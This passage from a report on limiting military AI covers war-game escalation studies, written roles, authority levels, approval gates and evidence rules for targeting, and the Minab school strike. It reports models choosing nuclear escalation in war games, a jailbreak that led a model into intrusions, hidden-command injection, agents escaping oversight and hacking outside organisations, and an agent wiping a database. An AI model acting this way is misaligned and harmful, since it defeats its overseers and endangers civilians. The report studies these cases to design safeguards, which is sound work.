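Much of the research builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played eight invented nations. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national-security experts in a war game about the United States and China. The models could be more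 aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their choices. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

Drinkall reused much of Rivera's design with newer models, so his study is also a partial replication. Expected civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and all three models showed the same upward trend. He takes this as a warning about systems that keep revising a plan as a crisis develops. The increase may also reflect the game, since every player has more to retaliate for after ten turns of conflict.

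In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw.

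These results are troubling, but each model was playing a leader who makes the decisions rather than an adviser. No cabinet could challenge its choices, and it faced no consequences from a simulated war. It might also have treated the exercise as strategic fiction and escalated to make a better story. The studies give good grounds for refusing to let a model choose the next move, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a staff asked a model for background and then made the decision itself.

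Wilcox and Metcalf describe one case that comes closer to this. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training used Donovan to help develop a US policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first one. But the scenario had not mentioned Taiwan, neither the students nor Donovan raised it, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission only at the end.

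Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models, because of their design, cannot arrive at a possibility that nothing in front of them suggests. One exercise is weak evidence for such a general claim. A vast amount of writing about China mentions Taiwan, so the model might well have raised it if asked directly which regional issues the proposal had missed. The students missed it too. The exercise does show that a group can't count on an assistant to volunteer what everyone has overlooked.

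In a defensible role, the software could take a proposed action and list how each named government responded to similar actions in the past, with a source for each entry. The staff would supply the list of governments and regions, so that Taiwan was included even if no one had it in mind that day. The software would not recommend an action, such as escalating, or estimate the chance of war.

### Dividing a job among several agents

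Some jobs need several of these tasks at once, and giving each task its own agent is one way to keep each role narrow. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines such a system for Brazil's navy, army and air force. A coordinating agent splits a request from a commander or staff officer into smaller tasks and passes them to specialised agents. Each specialised agent can use only the tools and data its role requires.

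The design covers four kinds of work. Decision support includes estimating threats and suggesting routes. Situational analysis involves comparing forces and finding gaps, such as an area that no radar covers. Feasibility studies help with slower decisions, such as which equipment to buy. Suggesting countermeasures calls for the most caution because it comes closest to combat. Agents may propose moving a unit or changing a ship's course, but a person must approve anything that would affect operations or weapons. The agents' freedom to act also varies with the level of command.

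Dividing the work this way makes faults easier to find. If a route crosses a flooded road, investigators can check whether the weather agent had the wrong data or the route agent ignored its output. But errors can also build up along the chain. If a request passes through four agents, each of which is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four steps will be correct only about 81 percent of the time. Attackers can also exploit the messages between agents. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on such systems succeeded up to 100 percent of the time when adequate safeguards were missing.

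The coordinating agent is the weak point in any attempt to limit roles. If it accepts any request, the user has a general-purpose assistant that draws on several specialists. An officer who asked it whether a target was valid might get an answer assembled from a date check, a map search and a threat estimate, even though no specialist had the role of validating targets. The coordinator also needs a written role that lists the requests it may divide among the specialists. The proposal is conceptual, and Braga and colleagues would still have to build a prototype and test it in a simulated exercise.

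### Writing the role down

A written role should let a stranger predict what the system will do with a given request. The table compares the full role of the target-file checker with a common type of bad role, "The system supports targeting." The day limits, like the checker's other numbers, are invented.

| Part of the role | The target-file checker | What goes wrong with "supports targeting" |
|---|---|---|
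| Task | Report whether the evidence in a proposed target file is current | It could mean any task from setting priorities to assessing a strike |
| Users | The officers who review files before the validation board meets | A commander may rely on an answer meant for an analyst |
| Inputs | One complete file, plus imagery and databases on an approved list | A rumour on social media counts as much as yesterday's image |
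| Output | "Current", "outdated" or "unable to tell", with the images and records used, their dates and a level of confidence | "This looks like a good target" is an acceptable answer |
| Meaning of the answers | "Outdated" if a newer image or record contradicts the file; "unable to tell" if sources conflict without settling the matter, or if the newest image is more than 30 days old for a building or 2 days old for a unit that can move; otherwise "current" | Nobody can say whether an answer was right |
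| Conditions of use | Planned targets on land, during target development, with the approved version of the model | Staff may use it on a moving target with minutes to spare |
| Excluded tasks | Proposing, ranking, altering or validating targets; estimating civilian harm; giving legal advice | Nothing is excluded, so every new use looks approved |
| Anything outside the role | Mark the file "not checked", give the reason and send it to a reviewer | The model does its best, and the user can't tell that it was guessing |

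The row on the meaning of the answers required a judgement that no software should make. A 30-day limit may be reasonable for a bridge but reckless for a warehouse in a city full of displaced people. In the example, the director of operations should set the limits, because he or she decides whether targets are valid. A shorter limit is safer but gives the reviewers more work. If cutting the limit for buildings to 14 days sent them 25 more files a day, and each took 10 minutes, they would have about four more hours of work a day.

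The last row matters because reviewers can give the checker the wrong file, even though they can't type questions into it. Suppose someone submits a file about a ship. The checker has no role at sea, and nobody has tested it there. If it compared the images anyway and returned "current", the reviewer would have no reason to doubt the result. "Not checked" must also look different from "current" on the screen.

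A headquarters can test a written role before anyone builds the software. Two officers who had no part in writing it each mark the same 20 sample requests as inside or outside the role. The samples should include awkward requests, such as a file with two buildings on it or a request to check a target again an hour before the strike. Wherever the officers disagree, the wording needs revision. If the role were written as "supports targeting", they would have little basis for marking any of the 20 requests as outside it.

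## Set the limits of authority

Two systems with the same role can have very different power. One program that looks for outdated target files might list them for an officer to read, while another might delete them. So a headquarters must also decide what each system may do before a person approves.

### Seven steps of authority

The table lists the steps from least to most authority. The last column shows what happens if no one responds, which is often the quickest way to tell which step a system is on.

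| Step | What the system may do | Military example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Reply to a question | A GenAI.mil chatbot explains a travel rule | Nothing happens |
| Flag | Point something out unasked | Maven puts a yellow box around a possible target in drone video | Nothing happens |
| Recommend | Propose a particular action | A ship's defence computer advises the crew to fire at a missile | Nothing happens |
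| Hold | Stop a process until a person releases it | The target-file checker keeps a file from the validation board | The process stays stopped |
| Act after approval | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person agrees | The Aegis ship-defence system chooses a weapon but needs permission to launch | The system does not act |
| Act unless stopped | Act by itself while a person watches | A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles | The system acts |
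| Act within preset bounds | Act with nobody watching, inside limits that people set beforehand | A naval mine attacks a submarine | The system acts |

The same machine can have different levels of authority at different times. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a ship-defence system that displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself.

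The biggest increase in authority is from acting after approval to acting unless stopped. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, a system that needs approval does nothing, but a system that only allows a veto attacks.

More authority does not always mean more danger. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979. Once its crew had activated it, the mine listened for enemy submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one, without further human approval. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, no civilian objects were present at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

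It makes sense to choose a step for each action rather than for the whole system. Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and attacks enemy ones, is doing this with its agents. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command's staff consider whether an agent may do each task alone or a human should check it. In October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all the agents' work still had a human in the loop.

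### How Aegis crews decide in advance what it may engage

Air-defence crews have set limits of this kind for decades. Aegis, which the US Navy developed in the 1970s, links a radar that can track more than 100 targets, computers that choose a weapon, and the ship's missile launchers. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, explains how a crew controls Aegis.

Before a deployment, the crew identify the likely threats in the area and write if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", which they load into the system. A rule can use a contact's position, height, course and speed, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. Under one hypothetical rule, the system would treat an air contact as hostile and engage it if the contact is within 30 kilometres, is approaching at more than 1,200 kilometres an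 hour and gives no friendly reply. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour would not match this rule. The crew should update the rules when the ship moves to another area, because the threats will be different.

The operating mode determines whether a match leads to a launch. Aegis can go from detection to launch by itself while an operator watches. Montgomery writes that the Navy instead deliberately requires an operator's permission before launch. The crew write this requirement into the rules and back it up with a Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed physical switch that can disable the launchers, so a badly written rule should not be able to cause a launch. Other ships' systems have similar operating modes. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for manuals, requires them to describe what combat systems can do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation.

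The captain therefore decides much about the use of force before any missile appears, and anyone aboard with access can read the rules. But the operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully trust the rules. Many were unsure how they interacted, and they knew that rough air or a cluttered coastline can make a radar miss real contacts or report false ones. Suppose one rule exempts aircraft on an airline route and another calls for engaging anything that dives towards the ship. If the crew cannot tell which rule applies to an airliner making an emergency descent, they haven't really set a limit.

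Weapons that search for targets far from their operators need limits on area and time as well. The Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, to find hidden missile launchers after the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work explains that leaders thought the risk of mistaken attacks was too high, especially if the search area or the mission grew. Directive 3000.09 requires such a weapon to finish within the time its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or get further input from an operator. A data link would have made that input possible for LOCAAS, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

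Limits like these work because sensors and clocks can measure speed, distance and time. Software cannot measure whether an action breaks the rule "Do nothing that might escalate the conflict." For an agent in a headquarters, the nearest equivalent to these measurable limits is a list of the files it may open, the tools it may use and the people it may write to.

### Instructions, permissions and gates

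The easiest way for a headquarters to enforce a limit is to add an instruction such as "never release a held file" to the text that the model receives before each task. The model will usually comply, but the instruction is only part of the text it processes, and other parts can outweigh it. Burak Oktenli, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes an attack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025. People linked to a state misled a model into treating the work as an authorised defensive exercise, and it then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations.

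Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to trick them. In 2026 agents from leading AI laboratories escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) adds that the agents in such cases had not been told to attack anything. A few incidents don't establish how often this happens, but the laboratories know their own models better than any headquarters will, and a list of forbidden acts cannot include those nobody thought of.

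Permissions are stronger, because they limit what an agent's account can reach. The language model inside the target-file checker can have an account that reads files but cannot change them, and no tool for releasing them. A hidden command in a document might cause the model to try to change or release a file, but the attempt would fail. Permissions offer less protection if they are too broad, or if the software that enforces them has a flaw the agent can exploit.

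They also apply to one step at a time, while harm can come from a series of steps. Suppose an agent may redirect a drone's camera, share a location with nearby units and change the order of a target list. Each action seems minor, but together they could put an aircraft over a building that is now at the top of its target list. Oktenli warns that a control that checks each action separately will miss this combined effect.

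A gate is separate software or hardware that blocks an action until a named person approves it. The keyed switch on an Aegis ship is a simple example. Oktenli wants the gate outside the model, ideally tied to hardware the model cannot control, so that an enemy who fools the model still has to get past the gate. He would keep the model's own safeguards as a first layer.

An approval should cover one specific action. If a reviewer releases a file at 14:05 and an analyst changes its coordinates at 14:10, the file should need a new approval. Approval gates take up people's time, so a headquarters should reserve them for actions that are sometimes acceptable and use permissions to block those that never are.

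A force should specify both the instruction and the gate before it buys the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system. An instruction is easy to rewrite later, but a supplier may need months to add a gate to software that was not designed to stop and wait.

### When people review more slowly than machines act

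A person who can stop a system has little authority over it if the system can act before they intervene. If an agent takes 300 small steps a minute and its supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will take another 50 steps before it stops. Oktenli calls this an authority vacuum. In his view, any action a system completes before a human can intervene has been "in practice, taken without authority", although the commander is still responsible for the result.

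His remedy is to make the system wait a fixed period for approval before a high-stakes action and abort if none arrives. A strike near protected civilian buildings would always need approval, while low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, would not. The system would also consult a person whenever its inputs became less trustworthy.

Oktenli's argument goes too far if it covers every fast system. A captain who puts Aegis into automatic mode has authorised a class of engagements in advance, and a launch that matches the rules is within that authority even if nobody had time to stop it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses this human decision to authorise force before deploying the weapon. Oktenli and Horowitz disagree mostly about when a person decides. Deciding early works if that person can predict fairly well what the system will do.

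ECHOTRIBBLE is an Army project to build agents that attack computer networks. An officer approving such a mission could not know which computers the agents would touch. Documents obtained by The Intercept and described by Help Net Security call for agents that find further targets on a network, copy themselves to other devices and then erase themselves. They would operate "with minimal human oversight" and report back as little as possible. Operators could choose what to attack and where at the start, but experts warned that the agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water company's, on the way. It is unclear whether the project has produced a working tool.

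#### Four properties of a system under human authority

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that having a "human in the loop" is an inadequate safeguard, because a person can be present without being able to change anything. They want the design itself to guarantee four properties.

A system is contestable if authorised people can reject or override its output without disrupting the rest of the work. It is traceable if they can see which model, version, data and rules produced the output. It has an escalation structure if unclear or high-stakes cases automatically go to a more senior reviewer. It must also be unable to execute by itself, meaning the model's output cannot directly trigger force, coercion or any other action with strategic consequences.

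The checker can have all four. A reviewer can overrule it by releasing a file, its report names the model version and the images, conflicting evidence goes to a senior officer, and the model has no means of approving a target. If reviewers could overrule the checker only by filing a complaint with the supplier, there would still be a human in the loop, but the checker would hardly be contestable.

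Wei and Shu present a design argument without experimental evidence, and they withhold the details of their own system as trade secrets. They worry mainly that a supplier could change or withdraw a model that an armed force depends on. Their ban on self-execution suits the planning and advisory systems they have in mind, but applying it to all military systems would forbid the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot.

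### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents for targeting and battle management. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The suppliers include Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. MeriTalk reports that the agents will support operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision-making under human supervision.

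The Pentagon promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Under these limits, the agents could answer questions, flag issues and make recommendations, but not act.

The promise about striking is clear, but "select" is harder to interpret. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that selection in military doctrine gradually narrows a pool of candidates. If agents look through 500 possible targets and show a commander five, they have removed 99 percent of the pool before the commander chooses. Sari also concludes that selection is not fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, which gives the Pentagon some support. A commander using Agent Network should at least be able to see what the agents left out and why.

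The project may also grow beyond giving options. Help Net Security says that under the Pentagon's January strategy, the project covers everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. An agent could pass coordinates to an aircraft after a commander ordered a strike, and the Pentagon could still truthfully say that the agent neither selected nor struck the target.

Critics doubt both that the agents are capable enough and that the Pentagon can control them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This limit is real for a model working alone. It matters less for an agent that passes hard calculations to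 ordinary software, though the agent still has to recognise which calculations are hard.

Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, told Defense One that he had seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. But he also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database. He worries most about confident agents that run without limits, records or a responsible person. A Pentagon intelligence security official described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network, so this doubt applies more to agents that staff build for themselves than to a central project with a few suppliers.

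The Pentagon's announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight but does not explain what would stop an agent from doing more than proposing options. A congressional committee could learn a lot by asking which tools the agents can use. If no tool lets them change a target list or send an order, the software enforces that limit. Otherwise, the limit depends on the agents following instructions.

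### What tight limits cost

Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack on a US destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require permission before firing. When the alarm sounds, the crew have less than five seconds to respond, and the missiles hit the ship. She chose the details to make her point, but the delay is a real problem. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so it gets about 10 kilometres closer while an operator takes 10 seconds to approve a launch.

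Defenders of computer networks have the same problem. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, wants agents that could respond to thousands of automated attacks at once, before a human can react. He says the Army's monitoring software already detects malicious activity about 90 percent of the time. That figure doesn't include how often the software mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and an agent that cut off a working supply system by mistake would also do damage. Army Cyber Command is therefore starting its agents with little authority and loosening the limits gradually. Eubank says none has strayed so far, The Vanguard USA reports.

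Approval is impossible if nobody can reach the approver. Horowitz expects that US forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important. The Belfer Center says better defences against drones will probably make semi-autonomous weapons less effective and fully autonomous ones more urgent. But it expects senior officials to restrict autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because a mistake could start a wider war.

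If a system follows Oktenli's rule and aborts when it has no approval, an enemy who knows the rule can defeat it by jamming its radio. A preset limit is the better choice if the targets are easy to recognise and few civilians are nearby, as with enemy warships far out at sea. In a city, the commander may lose a target if the weapon aborts when it loses contact, but a weapon that continues may kill people whom nobody checked for.

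Some analysts want headquarters to speed up as well. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that present military staffs are too slow and that AI cuts decision time from days to minutes. But the time saved depends on which step is slow. If a staff takes two days to prepare a target file, a person's 10-minute approval adds about a third of one percent to that time. Automating the preparation could save a day, far more than removing the approval would. Annett and Giordano add that commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace. Two opposing systems built for speed could otherwise keep reacting to each other faster than anyone could follow.

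### Releasing a file that the checker has held

Ordinary code places the checker's holds and keeps each one until a reviewer logs in and releases that version of the file.

A hold still needs a deadline so that files don't go unreviewed. Suppose the checker holds 20 files a day and a reviewer needs 10 minutes for each. If all 20 files arrive together in the morning, one reviewer will need 3 hours and 20 minutes to clear them, and two will need 1 hour and 40 minutes. With two reviewers, the headquarters could set a two-hour limit.

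| Case | Who may release the file | Time limit | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planned target | A reviewer who did not help build the file | 2 hours | The file stays held and goes to the director of operations |
| The reviewer cannot settle whether the evidence is current | The director of operations or a named deputy | The next board meeting | The file misses that meeting |
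| Planned target that may soon move | A named duty officer, by telephone if necessary | 5 minutes | The file stays held, and the commander on the scene receives the warning |

In all of these cases, the file stays on hold when time runs out. Automatic release would turn the hold into a delay, and on a busy day outdated files would reach the board because the reviewers were overworked.

The last row covers fleeting targets. Suppose the checker has held a file on a missile launcher because the newest image in it is three days old, and the crew now appear to be packing up. They may be gone in 20 minutes. The reviewer would need 20 minutes for the two files ahead of this one and another 10 for this one, so the review would finish too late. The duty officer can instead ask whether a drone is watching the launcher. Live video may confirm where the launcher is, but the old image may also be the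 only evidence of who lives next door, so the officer has to ask about that as well.

If the officer releases the file, the "outdated" mark stays on it, along with the officer's name and reason. The people who validate the target and order the attack can then see the warning.

A launcher that a drone found five minutes ago has no prepared file, and the checker's role covers only planned targets. The checker therefore does not hold the strike, and the commander on the scene uses the faster process in the joint targeting manual. If the headquarters later wants the checker's help with such targets, it should begin by letting the checker flag old evidence without holding strikes. The checker's mistakes would then take up a few seconds of the commander's time, whereas a wrong hold could let the launcher fire.

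Officers who are merely impatient will be tempted to use the urgent route. The director of operations should count how often officers use it. If they release 15 of the day's 20 held files as urgent, the checker is in practice only flagging files, and the headquarters has lost a safeguard that its written procedures still include.

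## Set the evidence each answer must carry

The officers who release held files have to rely on the checker's report, so a headquarters should specify what each report must contain. Intelligence agencies already have such rules for human analysts, and most of those rules need only small changes to work for software.

### What US analysts must show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, covers how analysts reason and express doubt, and its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, covers how they cite sources. The first version of ICD 203 followed a 2004 law that Congress passed partly because of the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. That estimate included confidence levels without explaining them.

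ODNI wrote both directives for intelligence assessments, so a headquarters that wants a chatbot or a checker to meet them should write them into the system's role. ODNI has begun to address AI as a source. Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard covers how analysts cite commercial services that use AI.

Under ICD 206, analysts add a numbered note whenever a judgement depends on a source. The note gives the source's originator, title and date, and an identifier the reader can use to retrieve it. Analysts should cite the most original source available, and they must say when the information is much older than the document that contains it.

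This last requirement matters most for a machine. A database exported this morning may contain an observation from 2016. Every claim in an output should therefore include its source, the date the fact was last observed, and the date it was published or copied. The software should calculate the claim's age from the observation date. It should also save a copy of each database entry it uses, since ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources for at least a year.

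ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and analysts express it on a fixed scale: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. Confidence depends on how well supported the judgement is. An analyst might write, "The unit is likely still in the barracks. We have low confidence in this judgement because our only image is from March." ODNI forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence because readers confuse them. A machine's output should also state the two separately and give the reason for its confidence.

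Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. "An image from March shows army lorries in the yard" is information. "The unit has not moved since" is an assumption, and "the site is a military objective" is a judgement that the checker has no authority to make. A program should label each statement as one of the three. Otherwise it may leave out the assumption that nothing has changed, on which most target files depend.

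### Letters and numbers for sources

NATO forces grade intelligence with a letter for the source and a number for the particular piece of information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
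| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

The two grades are separate because an informant's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. An F may only mean that the informant is new, so it is not the worst grade.

A role-bound system should display the collectors' grades and not make up its own. If a report has no grade, the output should show F6, so that a fluent summary doesn't make an unknown source look like a good one. But the grades don't account for age. An image graded A1 in 2016 keeps that grade ten years later, even if someone has since rebuilt the site.

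### Positive identification

US forces normally need positive identification before they attack. The rules-of-engagement card carried by American ground troops into Iraq in 2003 defined this as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Troops without that certainty had to contact the next higher commander.

Identification here means establishing what the target is now, so the evidence for any output about a target needs a maximum age. The limit should depend on how fast each fact can change. A building's coordinates may stay correct for decades, its use for months, and the number of people inside for an hour. The checker's limits of 30 days for a building and 2 days for a mobile unit apply to evidence about what is on the site, and would be far too long for a claim that nobody is at home next door.

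The instruction to contact a commander is just as useful, because it tells troops what to do when they are unsure. A language model will usually produce an answer unless the software gives it an alternative. Every role that could affect the use of force should therefore include the reply "insufficient evidence", which sends the case to a named person. The checker's equivalent reply is "unable to tell".

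### How well language models cite and judge their own confidence

A machine can follow the form of all these rules and still give wrong citations. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, GPT-4o left about 30 percent of its individual statements unsupported. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists assessed about 3,000 answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent.

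Newer models may cite better, and a checker that reads a few approved documents has an easier task than an assistant that searches the web. But even a small error rate could affect many reports. If each report had ten citations, and each citation had an independent 2 percent chance of failing to support its claim, about 37 of the day's 200 reports would contain at least one bad citation.

The software can require the model to copy the exact passage it relies on, and ordinary code can then confirm that the passage appears in the document. This catches invented sources and altered quotations, but not a real passage that fails to support the claim, such as a report about the warehouse across the road. People still need to read a sample of the answers to catch those errors.

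Stated confidence is a weaker guide than citations. Phan and colleagues (2025) asked leading models for a confidence figure with each answer to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. The models got most answers wrong while claiming to be sure, and their calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, exceeded 70 percent. The exam exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that earlier models had failed. Even so, a headquarters has good reason not to show reviewers a model's own confidence figure. The checker's confidence level should come from how often it was right about similar files in tests.

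Models can learn to decline to answer when they are uncertain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that common tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got only 26 percent wrong, yet it answered almost as many correctly, 22 percent compared with 24 percent for o4-mini. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that requiring a system to reply "insufficient evidence" when it lacks support for an answer need not make it much less useful.

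### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Death tolls vary, and ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported that 168 students and 14 teachers died.

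The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. ARY News reports that the wall and separate entrance dividing the school from the base date from 2016, while the Los Angeles Times reports that the work appears to have been complete by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School* notes that anyone could see the painted walls on Google Earth.

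The US military's records did not reflect any of this. According to ClearanceJobs, the Guardian reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified the school as a military facility and that nobody had updated it since at least 2016. One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials also relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which is slightly older but shows a school. The military's image may have been older than reported or less clear, or nobody may have recognised the school in it.

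#### What the investigations have found

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is public comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They described a series of small failures to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise more than 1,000 targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours in earlier wars to minutes.

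Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory. The officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about Minab.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding but could support later court cases. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

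The Pentagon's own report has been almost complete for months. In October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. They do not appear to have released it since. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

#### AI's part in the strike

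According to Hindustan Times, the officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these have already caught some anomalies.

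The officials have not said whether Maven proposed the school or only ranked a site that staff had entered, or whether Claude or any other language model processed the file. It is also not publicly known whether the screen showed how old the evidence was. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean that people trusted a ranking program, a language model or a digital map too much.

ClearanceJobs quotes The Guardian's explanation: "A chatbot did not kill those children. People failed to update a database". The Guardian adds that other people had built a system fast enough to make this failure lethal. The Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) goes further, arguing that the debate about AI obscures human guilt.

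The evidence strongly supports the Guardian's account of where the error began. The entry was wrong years before the campaign, and a staff with paper maps could have made the same mistake. But the entry did harm only because nobody caught it in time, and the software may have contributed to that. It shortened the work during which someone might have noticed the error, and some staff thought it was running a check that it wasn't. A headquarters can prevent that misunderstanding by stating in each output what the system did not check.

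#### Which rule would have caught the error

A maximum age for evidence would have had the best chance of catching the outdated image. The checker's limit for buildings is 30 days, so a seven-year-old image leads to "unable to tell", and ordinary code can apply that rule even if nobody suspects the image is old. A date beside each claim would also have exposed the problem, but only if an officer preparing more than 1,000 targets had stopped to read it.

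The age limit would only have forced someone to get a newer image. The wall, the pitch and the painted walls were already there in 2019, so software comparing the new image with one from that year might have reported no important change and confirmed the error. The checker must therefore compare a new image with the claim in the file. Asking whether the image looks like a military compound could have exposed the error.

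The other rules would have helped less. Source grades would have done little, since an official database usually earns a good grade. A confidence level based on how many records agreed might have made things worse. No rule about outputs could have retrieved the analyst's note from a system the software could not read, but a list of unsearched systems might have led someone to look there.

This assumes that commanders would have kept the rule in force. The officials blamed part of the failure on pressure to finish quickly, and a commander under such pressure may waive an age limit. If one does, the file should record the waiver and the age of the evidence, so that the next person to approve the target can see both.

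### What the rules cost

Evidence rules take time to follow. Suppose a limit on the age of evidence had held back 300 of the first 1,000 targets in Iran (the 300 is invented), and an analyst needed 20 minutes to check each one against a new image. Ten analysts would have finished in 10 hours. That delay is small for buildings that have stood for years but far too long for a missile launcher that is about to move.

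When an emergency leaves no time for full sourcing, ICD 206 lets analysts issue an assessment without it, but they must reissue the assessment with its sources within 30 days. Readers can correct their view when the sources arrive, but nobody can undo a strike, so an exception for target files should cover only background material, not the evidence for what is on the site.

Too many citations can also hide the few that matter. *Show Your Work*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, argues that a reader with forty footnotes understands the evidence no better than a reader with none, because nothing shows which sources drove the conclusion. At 30 seconds per citation, a reviewer would need 6 hours and 40 minutes a day to check the checker's 20 held files if each had 40 citations, and half an hour if each had three. ODNI tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists and encourages a short statement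 of which sources matter most and where they conflict. The checker should show the two or three sources that decided its answer and put the rest behind a link.

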